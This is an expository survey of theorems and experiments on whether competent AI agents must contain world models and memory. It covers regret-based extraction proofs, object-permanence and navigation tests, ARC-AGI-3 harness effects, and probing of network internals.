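The theorem applies to an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. The agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. It observes the state exactly. It never randomizes, so the same goal and history always produce the same action.

The agent has to accept goals. The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. An experimenter can combine simple goals into an ordered sequence, whose length is the goal's *depth*, n, and can join sequences with "or". Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely the repair is to work and how hard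 engineers are to find.

The agent can be imperfect, but for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The *failure rate* δ is a form of *regret*, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible success. If the best possible robot would deal with the faulty machine 80% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.25 must do so at least 60% of the time.

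Suppose a robot can push a door that opens with probability P and then swings shut. An experimenter who wants to learn P from the robot's behaviour, without watching the door, can give it a goal that it can meet in two ways. The robot succeeds if it moves left first and the door then opens at most k times in ten pushes, or if it moves right first and the door then opens more than k times. The robot can't influence the outcome of the pushes, so its first move is in effect a bet on how many times the door will open.

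If P is 0.7, the probability of six or fewer openings is 0.35, so at k = 6 the robot should move right. The probability of seven or fewer is 0.62, so at k = 7 it should move left. As the experimenter raises k one step at a time, an optimal robot therefore switches from right to left between k = 6 and k = 7, which shows that P is near 0.7. Any P between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, so ten pushes locate P to within about a tenth, and more pushes would locate it more precisely.

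An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong point, but not far from the right one. With δ = 0.5, it can take the worse bet whenever that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. This allows a mistake at k = 6, where the chances are 0.35 and 0.65, and at k = 7, where they are 0.38 and 0.62. At k = 5 and k = 8, the worse bet has only a 0.15 chance of winning, so the robot must take the better one. Its first "at most" bet must therefore come at 6, 7 or 8.

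By repeating this for every combination of state, action and outcome, the experimenter gets an estimate of the whole table of transition probabilities, which is the T in the formula for updating a belief state. For each entry, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push adds two steps to the goal, one to reach the door and push it and one for the outcome. The opening move adds one more, so a goal with fifty pushes has depth 101. For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.071 if δ = 0 and at most 0.10 if δ = 0.5. The standard error in estimating a fair coin's chance of heads from 50 tosses is also 0.071, so questioning a perfect robot guarantees an estimate about as good as one from pushing the door 50 times.

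Because the bound shrinks as n grows, even an agent that usually fails must know its environment well if it fails no more often on long enough goals. With δ = 0.99, the bound for P = 0.5 falls to 0.1 at a depth of 5,001. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01 and n = 101, even a perfect agent's bound is 0.014, which is larger than P, so the bets can't distinguish an event that happens once in a hundred tries from one that never happens. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent of limited skill or horizon need not learn such events.

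Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes don't need a model of this kind. If a robot only has to open a door with its next move, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. Suppose that pushing, pulling and knocking all work equally well. Any of them is a best choice, whether they work 10% of the time or 90%, so an optimal robot may behave identically in both environments. Richens and colleagues use this argument to prove that no procedure could extract even a rough estimate of P from such an agent.

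The paper presents its main theorem as a reply to Brooks and concludes that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. Brooks's robots each had a few built-in aims and couldn't be given an arbitrary sequence of goals, so they are not counterexamples to the theorem, nor does it show that they contained world models. Both sides can be right if reacting to current input is enough for a fixed set of simple jobs but taking on new ones requires a world model.

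### An extraction experiment

Richens and colleagues tried extracting models from agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering, and applied a simplified version of the extraction procedure to them. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000.

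Longer goals didn't help much when the agent had little experience. Increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 cut the average error from 0.066 to 0.031 for the most experienced agents, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for the least experienced. The procedure seems to have recovered most of what the agents had learned, and the remaining error is probably in the agents' own estimates. The environment has 100 combinations of state and action, so 500 steps provide about five tries of each. For a probability of 0.2, that leaves a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.04 after 10,000 steps.

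Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The extraction still worked, which is encouraging because few realistic agents will have a low failure rate on every goal. But the researchers built each agent with an explicit world model and had it plan with that model. The experiment therefore shows that their procedure can find a model known to be there, but it is a weak test of whether competence *requires* one.

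### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state, which seriously limits its relevance here. Such an agent has nothing out of view to track, so even a perfect one wouldn't need external awareness as this reference uses the term. Cifuentes (2026) removed that assumption, along with the assumption that the agent never randomizes, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

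A randomizing agent can do tolerably well while knowing nothing. If it flips a coin to choose between the two bets, it wins half the time, and the best possible agent wins at most all of the time, so its failure rate is never above 0.5. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5. The agent then has to favour the better bet whenever that bet is clearly better. When the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, for example, an agent with δ = 0.1 must choose the better bet at least 78% of the time. The experimenter looks for the value of k at which the agent's preference crosses 50%. With N pushes, the error is at most

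√( 2P(1 − P)L ÷ N ) + 2L ÷ 3N + 1 ÷ N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − 2δ) )

For P = 0.5 and 50 pushes, this is 0.11 at δ = 0, compared with 0.071 for an agent that doesn't randomize. At δ = 0.4 it is 0.18, compared with 0.091. Randomizing can make the experimenter's estimate less accurate, but it can't keep the agent from revealing what it knows.

Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough when the agent doesn't randomize. The experimenter can ask the robot to choose between several openings in a row and several failures in a row, with no need to count successes. If P is 0.7, three openings in a row have a probability of 0.343 and a single failure has a probability of 0.3, so an optimal robot chooses the openings. Four openings in a row have a probability of only 0.240, so it chooses the failure. Those two choices are both correct only if P is between 0.68 and 0.72. With two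 questions involving at most four pushes, the experimenter has located P more precisely than with the ten-push version.

Cifuentes proves that the same error bound holds under partial observability, even if every state looks the same to the agent. For example, a blind robot with the either-or goal about the door can make its first move and then wander at random. Because it can get from anywhere to anywhere, it will eventually reach the door and push it ten times, while somebody who can see the door counts the openings. The robot needs to know only P, and only for its first move, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it did.

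Cifuentes points this out and adds that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true state. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about its surroundings. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since random wandering would no longer be the best strategy.

So Cifuentes's theorem does not establish external awareness in the blind robot. It requires an agent to have information about how its surroundings change, such as the 0.1 chance that a door changes in a minute, but not about their current state, such as the 0.85 probability that one particular door is still closed. A robot without information about the current state has no record of its surroundings to keep or update, however good its model of how they change.

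### Why low regret requires memory

Nayebi's memory theorem concerns the record an agent keeps of past observations. Suppose a delivery robot enters a building through a red lobby or a blue lobby, equally often. The lobbies lead to separate corridors that look identical, but the robot has to turn left at the end of one and right at the end of the other. A robot with no memory must behave the same way in both. If it turns left with probability q, it succeeds with probability q in one corridor and 1 − q in the other, so its average success rate is one half whatever q is. A robot that remembers the colour of the lobby can succeed every time.

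The general version compares pairs of histories that end in the same observation. The agent bets on whether a fixed sequence of actions will produce a certain result. Suppose the right bet after one history is the wrong bet after the other, and in each case the right bet wins with probability at least ½ + γ. An agent whose memory is the same after both histories then has an average regret over the pair of at least

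½ × 4γ ÷ (1 + 2γ)

As γ approaches ½, the right bet becomes certain and the lower bound on regret approaches ½, as in the corridors. If the correct turn works 80% of the time, γ is 0.3 and the regret is at least 0.375, because the memoryless robot succeeds half the time while the best robot succeeds 80% of the time.

The theorem requires the two histories to end in the same observation. This excludes a robot that parks beside a line to mark whether a door was closed, because if it could see the mark when it had to choose, the two observations would differ. In the cases the theorem covers, the information therefore has to come from the agent's own memory.

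Nayebi's guarantee depends on regret averaged over all the tests. This is more realistic than a limit on regret for every goal, but an average can hide a specific weakness. If 2% of a robot's tests involve the look-alike corridors and it does everything else perfectly, its average regret is only 1% even with no memory of the lobby. Inferring memory from a good score therefore requires knowing how many of the tests depended on it.

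One bit of memory, for the colour of the lobby, is also enough for the corridor robot. This is far less than a belief state with a probability for everything the robot can't see. Nayebi proves that simple bets can't, in general, show more than which outcome is more likely. For example, a robot should bet on "closed" whether it gives that outcome a probability of 0.94, 0.85 or 0.64.

Nayebi recovers the probability itself by having the agent choose between betting on an event and entering a lottery with known odds. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.85 to a door being closed should prefer betting that it is closed to entering an 80% lottery, but prefer a 90% lottery to that bet. With K lotteries at evenly spaced odds and an average regret of δ̄, the mean squared error in the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most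 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15.

Ordinary choices can work like these lotteries. The door robot's threshold of two thirds came from comparing a 20-second detour with a 30-second delay at a closed door, so changing the detour's length changes the threshold. After a minute facing the wall, a robot that minimizes its average time should accept a detour of 25 seconds and refuse one of 27, so its probability that the door is closed is between 0.83 and 0.90. A robot that chooses well for detours of many lengths, after many different histories, must keep something equivalent to a belief about the door.

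Kaelbling and colleagues showed that a belief state is *sufficient* for acting well when the agent can't observe everything. Nayebi's theorems show that the parts of the belief state that success depends on are also *necessary*. Of these proofs, Nayebi's come closest to showing that a competent agent needs external awareness, because they concern information about things the agent can't determine from its current observation.

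### From recoverable to represented

An experimenter can recover a probability from an agent's choices even if nothing inside the agent represents that probability. In the ten-push procedure, the agent answers several separate questions, making only a first move for each, and the experimenter combines those moves to estimate P. An agent with a separate rule for every question would give the same answers.

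Richens and colleagues argue that a capable network must encode a world model in its internal activity, because that activity determines its choices. This is true of the network's activity across all goals taken together, but its activity while pursuing one goal may contain only the choice that goal requires. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or for anything else.

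The usual objection to a table of separate answers, that it would soon become too large to store, is weaker here because the proof needs only about n either-or goals for each transition. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so 100 goals for each would make a table of 200,000 entries, small enough to store on a phone. Whoever filled in the table correctly would need to know the probabilities, and the table would contain that information spread across its entries. But it still wouldn't have an internal state that stood for P and guided the agent's different choices about the door.

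Changing the environment could help to show whether an agent uses a single stored value for P or separate rules. Suppose someone fits a stiffer spring, so that the door now opens only 30% of the time. An agent with a single value will at first bet as if P were still 0.7 and get many of the bets wrong. Once it has revised that value, it should get all of them right, including bets it hasn't tried since the change. An agent with separate rules would have to relearn them one at a time.

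Researchers can also look inside the network, change the activity that seems to encode a fact, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Richens and colleagues think that relying on this to establish a world model risks circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to act sensibly on an altered representation assumes that it has a causal world model. But researchers can test whether the agent acts sensibly instead of assuming that it will. The procedure Richens and colleagues propose has a different advantage, which is that it uses only the agent's choices and no trained probe, so the world model it finds can't have come from the probe.

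The procedure recovers the environment's true probabilities to within some error, rather than the agent's beliefs about them. Richens and colleagues describe a variant that recovers those beliefs. If the agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, whether or not that model is correct, the same questions reveal the model with the same accuracy. This variant would be useful for finding an agent's mistakes, but it can't show that the agent has a model, because it assumes one.

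### What behaviour leaves open

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether the competence the original theorem requires can exist. They prove that a suboptimal memoryless agent can't keep any fixed failure rate below 1 on goals of unlimited depth. Small shortcomings can multiply, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to complete each leg of a journey is only 37% as likely to complete 100 legs. This undercuts the idea that an agent with a high failure rate must know its environment very accurately if its goals are long enough, since a suboptimal memoryless agent won't maintain that failure rate on such goals.

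Lu and colleagues certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. For each transition, they ask the agent a series of either-or questions and work out the range of probabilities its answers imply. If the true probability falls within that range, they certify the transition. They report that at n = 100, the error for a certified transition is at most 0.67%, compared with 5.31% under the earlier bound.

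This requires having the true probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance, which is easy in a simulator and often hard elsewhere. It also makes the low errors for certified transitions not very surprising, because the filter discards transitions for which the agent's answers don't fit the truth. A maze experiment provides better evidence. The agent reliably fetched a key and unlocked a door when these were placed at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed at uncertified ones.

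Bad performance is especially hard to interpret. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of its environment in which the same behaviour would count as competent. If a robot keeps driving to a blocked corridor, its behaviour on those goals is consistent with either a wrong map or a correct map and bad planning.

The theorems also assume that the experimenter knows what the agent is trying to do. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. Someone who saw only the landing couldn't tell whether the drone had a false belief or a bad goal. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem by having the experimenter set the goals and assuming that the agent pursues them.

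An agent can perform perfectly without knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a gentle push and a hard push each open a door half the time. They might work on the same occasions, or a hard push might work exactly when a gentle one would fail. An agent that gets only one attempt on each occasion doesn't need to know which is true, and Nayebi proves that knowing the effects of each action doesn't in general settle such questions.

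A more basic limit, as Nayebi remarks, is that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. If every delivery is on the ground floor, the robot can have a perfect record whether or not it knows that the building has an upstairs. If both corridors required a left turn, a robot that had forgotten the lobby would do as well as one that remembered it.

Most of the assumptions also fail for real agents. A robot that falls down the stairs can't go back and try 50 more times, and neither can a program that has deleted the only copy of a file. Office layouts and opening hours change, so the probabilities aren't fixed. Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, which excludes them from the original theorem, though not from Cifuentes's or Nayebi's. Most real tasks have deadlines, unlike a goal of reaching a state "eventually".

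The procedure doesn't work on many trained agents, because they do one job and can't accept a goal such as moving left and then getting a door open at most six times. A language model can accept such a goal in words, but measuring its regret on goals of this kind would still require knowing the best success rate that any agent could achieve. Richens and colleagues could calculate that rate for an environment with 20 states, but nobody can calculate it for an ordinary office.

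## Behavioural tests of what an agent knows beyond its current input

Researchers can test what an agent knows without knowing the best possible success rate, by setting up situations in which an agent that only senses would behave differently from one that keeps track of its surroundings. They can hold the agent's current input fixed and vary a hidden fact, such as whether the door behind the robot is open. They can also vary the input while the facts stay the same. For example, a robot that reaches the same junction by two different corridors should take the same route from there, because how it arrived doesn't change what lies ahead.

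Both kinds of test need controls. A robot that always takes the detour will be right whenever the door is closed, whatever it remembers, and one that steers badly may miss an open doorway even if it remembers that the door was open.

### Objects that go out of sight

For about a century, psychologists have tested infants for *object permanence*, the understanding that objects continue to exist when nobody can see them. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a simulated 3D arena for running similar tests on computer programs. One of the ten levels in its standard set of 900 tasks covers object permanence and working memory.

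Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the arena to compare trained agents with 30 children aged four to seven. In one task, a reward falls into one of three walled enclosures, and the player has to choose the right ramp because there is no way back out. In another, the reward drops into one of several holes in the floor. In a third, taken from experiments on chicks, it rolls to one side and disappears behind a wall. Each task has a control version with a similar layout in which the reward stays visible, because the walls are transparent, the holes are shallow or there is no wall in the way.

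A player could pass the first two tasks by going to wherever it last saw the reward. To prevent this, some of the rolling tasks have a blackout that starts while the reward is midway between the two sides. When the lights come back on, the player must infer where the reward went from how it was moving, or from which wall is tall enough to hide it. Looking behind the largest wall would often work in these tasks, but not in those with three equal enclosures or a floor full of holes. Even going to where the reward was last visible requires a record of something out of view, but the blackout also requires a model of how things move, because the record is out of date by the time the lights return.

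Voudouris and colleagues also wrote a simple program that approaches any reward it sees, avoids danger zones and walks around walls, but remembers nothing. They count an agent's results as robust evidence of object permanence only if the agent beats both this program and random movement. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed by the program, by random movement and by two versions of Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns a model of how its environment changes. Dreamer 3 trained on simple tasks and visible rewards, and Dreamer 4 also trained on 300 of the hidden-reward tasks.

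| Task | Random | Program without memory | Dreamer 3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosures, reward visible | 12.5 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Enclosures, reward hidden | 6.7 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| Holes, reward visible | 8.7 | 58.0 | 70.4 | 20.8 |
| Holes, reward hidden | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Rolling, reward visible | 7.2 | 68.4 | 40.6 | 26.6 |
| Rolling, reward hidden | 3.1 | about 48 | 21.4 | 25.4 |

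The tests with holes provide the clearest evidence that an agent lacked object permanence. Dreamer 3 reached the right hole 70% of the time when the reward was visible, but only 6% when it wasn't. Its failure with enclosures that hid the reward is weak evidence, because it almost always failed with transparent ones too.

Dreamer 4 did about equally well on the rolling tasks whether or not it could see the reward, as an agent with object permanence should. But a program without memory passed nearly twice as many of the hidden versions as Dreamer 4 did, probably because walking around walls often leads to whatever is behind them. Comparing only Dreamer 4's own results on the hidden and visible versions would have made it look much better than it was.

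Children passed 74% of the tasks they played, compared with 20% for Dreamer 3, the best of the trained agents. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that only the children showed robust object permanence. This seems right, but the agents also had more basic problems. A Dreamer agent trained only on the simplest tasks passed 80% of them, while the four that trained further passed between 9% and 18%, which is worse than moving at random. The later training seems to have overwritten the earlier training. The children could repeat the practice tasks as often as they liked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what this type of agent could learn with better training.

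### Taxi routes

Two taxis at the same corner have the same onward routes to a shared destination, whichever streets they took to get there. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this fact to test transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks on lists of directions through Manhattan, each with a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "southwest". The networks learned to predict the next move without being given a map.

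The predicted move was almost always legal. A network trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when two routes brought it to the same corner with the same destination, it usually accepted some onward routes after one of them but rejected the same onward routes after the other. It scored 0.10 out of 1 on this check, while a network trained on random walks through the city scored 0.50.

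Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's directions. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan.

The networks also had trouble with detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-route network's moves with other legal ones, its share of valid trips fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network's share was still 97% with half its moves replaced. With three quarters replaced, it was 74%, or 51% if the replacement was always the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

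A network can predict moves accurately and still have an incoherent map, because predicting one move is an easy test. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each a thousand rows high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) similarly found, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, that Manhattan's roughly 4,500 intersections fall into only 104 groups when sorted by which moves are legal there. A network that mistakes one intersection for another in the same group will still give a legal move, and the error may not show until several moves later.

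Training data made a large difference. Shortest routes never show what happens after a wrong turn, while random walks go everywhere. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on artificial games coped almost perfectly with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### From predicting orbits to predicting forces

Another way to test what a network has learned is to give it a little data on a new task and see what it predicts for the remaining cases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to orbital motion. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits from their geometry, and Isaac Newton later explained them by masses and forces, which also let him solve many other problems. If a network that predicts orbits has organized its information as Newton did, it should need very little additional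 data to predict forces.

Researchers trained a transformer on ten million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' later positions. They then gave it the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points badly.

They also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. For one sample, the best-fitting formula was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. Four other samples each gave a different formula. A predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

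A network can predict positions well without any information about forces. In a steady circular orbit around a fixed sun, each coordinate follows the rule

next = 2c × current − previous

where c depends only on how far around the planet moves between readings, and three earlier readings are enough to calculate it. The rule contains no masses and no forces, and it would be useless for predicting them.

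The comparison isn't entirely fair to the transformer, because a planet's mass can hardly be inferred from its orbit. A light planet and a heavy one at the same distance move in the same way, but the force on the heavy one is greater. However, a network that applied Newton's law with an average mass would still predict forces that fell with the square of the distance, so the missing information about mass can't explain the strange formulas.

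Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the result depends on how the network is set up. They had a transformer predict positions as continuous numbers instead of choosing among thousands of small intervals, and they added noise to the earlier positions during training. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also restricted its attention to the immediate past, it developed representations of Newtonian force. A network with a long record of positions can fit a curve to the whole orbit, whereas one with only the latest few has to compute how the motion is changing. A longer memory can therefore make a network less likely to learn a model of change.

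Vafa and colleagues' test produced similar results for Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games was no better than an untrained one at giving identical boards the same answer on new tasks (0.70 against 0.71 out of 1), and it was worse at giving different boards different answers (0.62 against 0.84). When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the board, the predicted board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. The networks seem to have learned only as much about the board as their original task required.

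### Rooms on video

A video of a walk through a flat can contain enough information to work out the layout, even if no single frame shows all of it. *Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which tests models that take both images and text on more than 5,000 questions about nearly 290 videos of real indoor scenes. The models did much worse than people, mostly because of errors in spatial reasoning rather than in recognizing objects or understanding language. They answered questions about distance better when they first wrote out a map of the room.

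Scores have since risen. *Cambrian-S* (2025) reports that a small model trained specifically on spatial tasks scored 67.5%, and 59.9% on a debiased version of the test meant to be harder to answer without looking at the video. *ViSRA* (2026) describes a method that raised another small model's score to 52.2% without such training, with the largest gains on questions about relative direction, route planning and the order in which things appeared.

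According to *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-5 was at or near the top on every measure in VSI-Bench but still did worse than people when it had to take another viewpoint. It was strong at estimating sizes and distances, probably because it had learned how large things usually are. If a model estimates that a sofa is two metres long because most sofas are, it may be right without having any record of that particular sofa.

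VSI-Bench also requires less memory than it might appear to. Cambrian-S, for example, receives 128 frames from across the video as a single input, so it never has to remember a frame it can no longer access. It still has to combine views from different positions into one layout, which a controller reacting to a single frame couldn't do.

The Cambrian-S researchers therefore proposed two further tests with longer recordings, one of recall and one of counting the distinct objects that appeared. For each test, they also designed a method that uses the model's predictions of what comes next in the recording. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) soon showed that a much simpler system could get an almost perfect score on the recall test. This system processed each frame separately, using a model that matches single images to text, and had no long-term memory.

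The critics tested the Cambrian-S counting method by playing the same ten-minute video up to five times in a row. Repeating the video adds no new objects, so a system that recognized the rooms would give the same count each time. They found that the method relies largely on the recordings never returning to a room. This is a serious flaw in a test of external awareness, because recognizing places already visited is a large part of keeping track of the surroundings.

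### Games without instructions

In an unfamiliar environment, an agent has to learn how things change before it can predict or plan. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a collection of small simulated worlds for testing this in people and AI models. The agent first explores without trying to earn a score, then answers questions about how the world works. This makes it harder to succeed by learning one routine that scores well. The researchers also keep some of the problems private so that models can't train on them.

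The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of puzzle games on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to discover what their actions do and what counts as winning. The grid shows much of the current state, so players mostly lack information about how the game works. Nothing changes until the player acts, so the games don't test whether an agent relies less on a record as it gets older, as the door robot should.

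Each level's score is the squared ratio of the human baseline number of actions to the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. According to the paper's April revision, the best score among leading models at release in March 2026 was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Completing only the first level of a five-level game at the human baseline is worth about 6.7%, so a model that did this in one game out of thirteen and scored nothing in the others would average about 0.50%.

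With help, the models could do more than these scores show. A *harness* is the software that sends the game to the model, passes back its actions and controls what the model can keep between turns. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness handcrafted by researchers and 97.1% with it. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. The Foundation concludes that the models could read the grid well enough, but that people had supplied the strategy for the first game.

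OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) found a more general problem with memory. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and short notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in better scores, and the Foundation doesn't accept results on the public games as a measure of progress. But the model and the games were the same in both conditions, so the difference must come from what the harness kept.

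ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model's best score on non-public games was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, had compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

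Astra's notes record the state of the game, its rules and the next steps of a plan. For example, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" means that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. If the notes contained everything relevant from the past, as a correct belief state does, preserving Astra's reasoning too should make little difference to the score. The gap between the scores with and without that reasoning therefore suggests that Astra often leaves out something it will need.

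Much of the Provider Adapter's benefit probably comes from how it handles long histories, not only from preserving private reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to preserve, yet Astra scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, a larger gap than at maximum effort.

The network's weights stay the same throughout the game, and its notes reach it as part of its input on every turn, so strictly speaking the network itself doesn't remember the game. The network and the stored notes together keep, update and use information about it. Meertens and colleagues argue that evaluations of awareness should work at different scales, because testing single drones may reveal little about what a swarm can do. Likewise, a claim that Astra has external awareness should specify which harness it was using.

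The 99.9% is probably the better guide to what the whole system can learn about an unfamiliar game, because people taking the test keep their train of thought between moves. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The 62.7% is a better measure of how well Astra can choose what to write down. Neither score is much evidence of how Astra would perform in uncertain environments, because an action in these games always has the same result in the same state.

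### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish a speaker's *competence*, what the speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, what the speaker says, including slips. The same distinction applies to artificial agents, whose performance can make them seem to know more or less than they do.

An agent can pass a test by using a shortcut, and experimenters can block only the shortcuts they have thought of. Cambrian-S presents a recall test designed to require memory, but an outside group showed that agents could pass it without memory.

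An agent can also fail despite having the relevant knowledge, as the taxi network trained on random walks did. Beckmann and colleagues found an accurate street map in its internal activity, even though Vafa and colleagues had concluded from its behaviour that it was far from having one.

The network sometimes lost track of the taxi's location on the map. In training, rides started about nine moves from their destination, while in the map-drawing test the typical distance was 32. Positions still at least 20 moves from the destination after 60 or more moves made up 5.4% of the test but only 0.1% of training. In these positions, the network's internal signal for the taxi's current location became much weaker, and the network sometimes gave a move that was legal at another corner but not at the taxi's own. Vafa and colleagues' comparison with randomly added errors couldn't rule out this explanation,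 because random errors aren't concentrated in unfamiliar situations.

The check with two routes to the same corner had a similar weakness, because it largely measured how difficult the rest of the trip was. Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct corner from the network after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the check. When they moved the destination farther away and left the two routes unchanged, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

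Losing track of its position doesn't explain all of the network's failures. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of test rides with no illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but success on the hardest detours rose only from 63% to 72%. A smaller network completed 77.5% of those detours without this help, although its internal activity encoded the streets slightly less accurately. Ranking the two networks by detour success would therefore put the one with the less accurate map first.

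For the network trained on shortest routes, the inspection supported Vafa and colleagues' original conclusion. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read its position at only 13% of intersections, compared with more than 99% for the random-walk network. The shortest-route network also completed none of the hardest detours. Both networks had scored close to 100% on the ordinary test of predicting the next move.

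## Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers can also look inside a network instead of inferring its contents from its behaviour. Beckmann and colleagues did this with the taxi networks. They read facts from the networks' internal activity, and they altered that activity to see how the behaviour changed. Most work of this kind depends on these two methods.

### Probes and interventions

Suppose a neural network controls the robot working with its back to the door, and one layer of the network holds 512 numbers at each moment. A researcher wants to know whether those numbers contain information about the door. She runs a few thousand trials, half with the door open and half with it closed. While the camera shows only the wall, she records the 512 numbers and labels the recording "open" or "closed". She then trains a probe to tell the two kinds of recording apart. A linear probe multiplies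 each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "closed" if the total is above zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels as often as possible.

A researcher has to test a probe on recordings that she kept out of its training. A probe with 512 weights could match almost any set of labels on a few hundred recordings, including labels she assigned by tossing a coin.

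The probe's score also needs a baseline. If the door was closed in 75% of the trials, a probe could score 75% by always answering "closed". A less obvious baseline is the score of a probe on an untrained network, because random weights scramble an input without erasing it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in a network built to predict moves in the board game Othello. When the network's weights were random, a probe could identify the contents of about 74% of the squares, compared with 53% for always guessing "empty". A probe that scored 74% on the trained network would therefore have given no evidence of what the network had learned.

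As with the robot vacuum, the probe may have found information that the rest of the network doesn't use, so she also needs an intervention. If she alters the 512 numbers so that the probe's output changes from "closed" to "open", the robot should drive to the doorway instead of taking the detour. Almost any large disturbance would change the robot's behavior, but few would produce this particular change, so a successful intervention is much better evidence than a successful probe.

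A failed intervention is harder to interpret than a successful one because the network may hold the same information in several places and restore what the researcher changed. In the Othello network, later layers partly undid an edit to an earlier one, so Li and colleagues had to repeat the edit layer by layer.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Simulated agents that can't see, hear or touch provide the clearest evidence that a trained agent can store the layout of a place it never directly sensed. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained such agents to find their way around 3D copies of real houses. On each trip, the agent starts somewhere in a house and receives a destination such as "five metres north and two metres west". It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees left or right, or stop. Its only sensor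 measures its own movement, which the simulator adds up into a position and heading relative to the start. No input directly indicates a wall, so the agent can discover one only by trying to move forward and not getting as far as it should.

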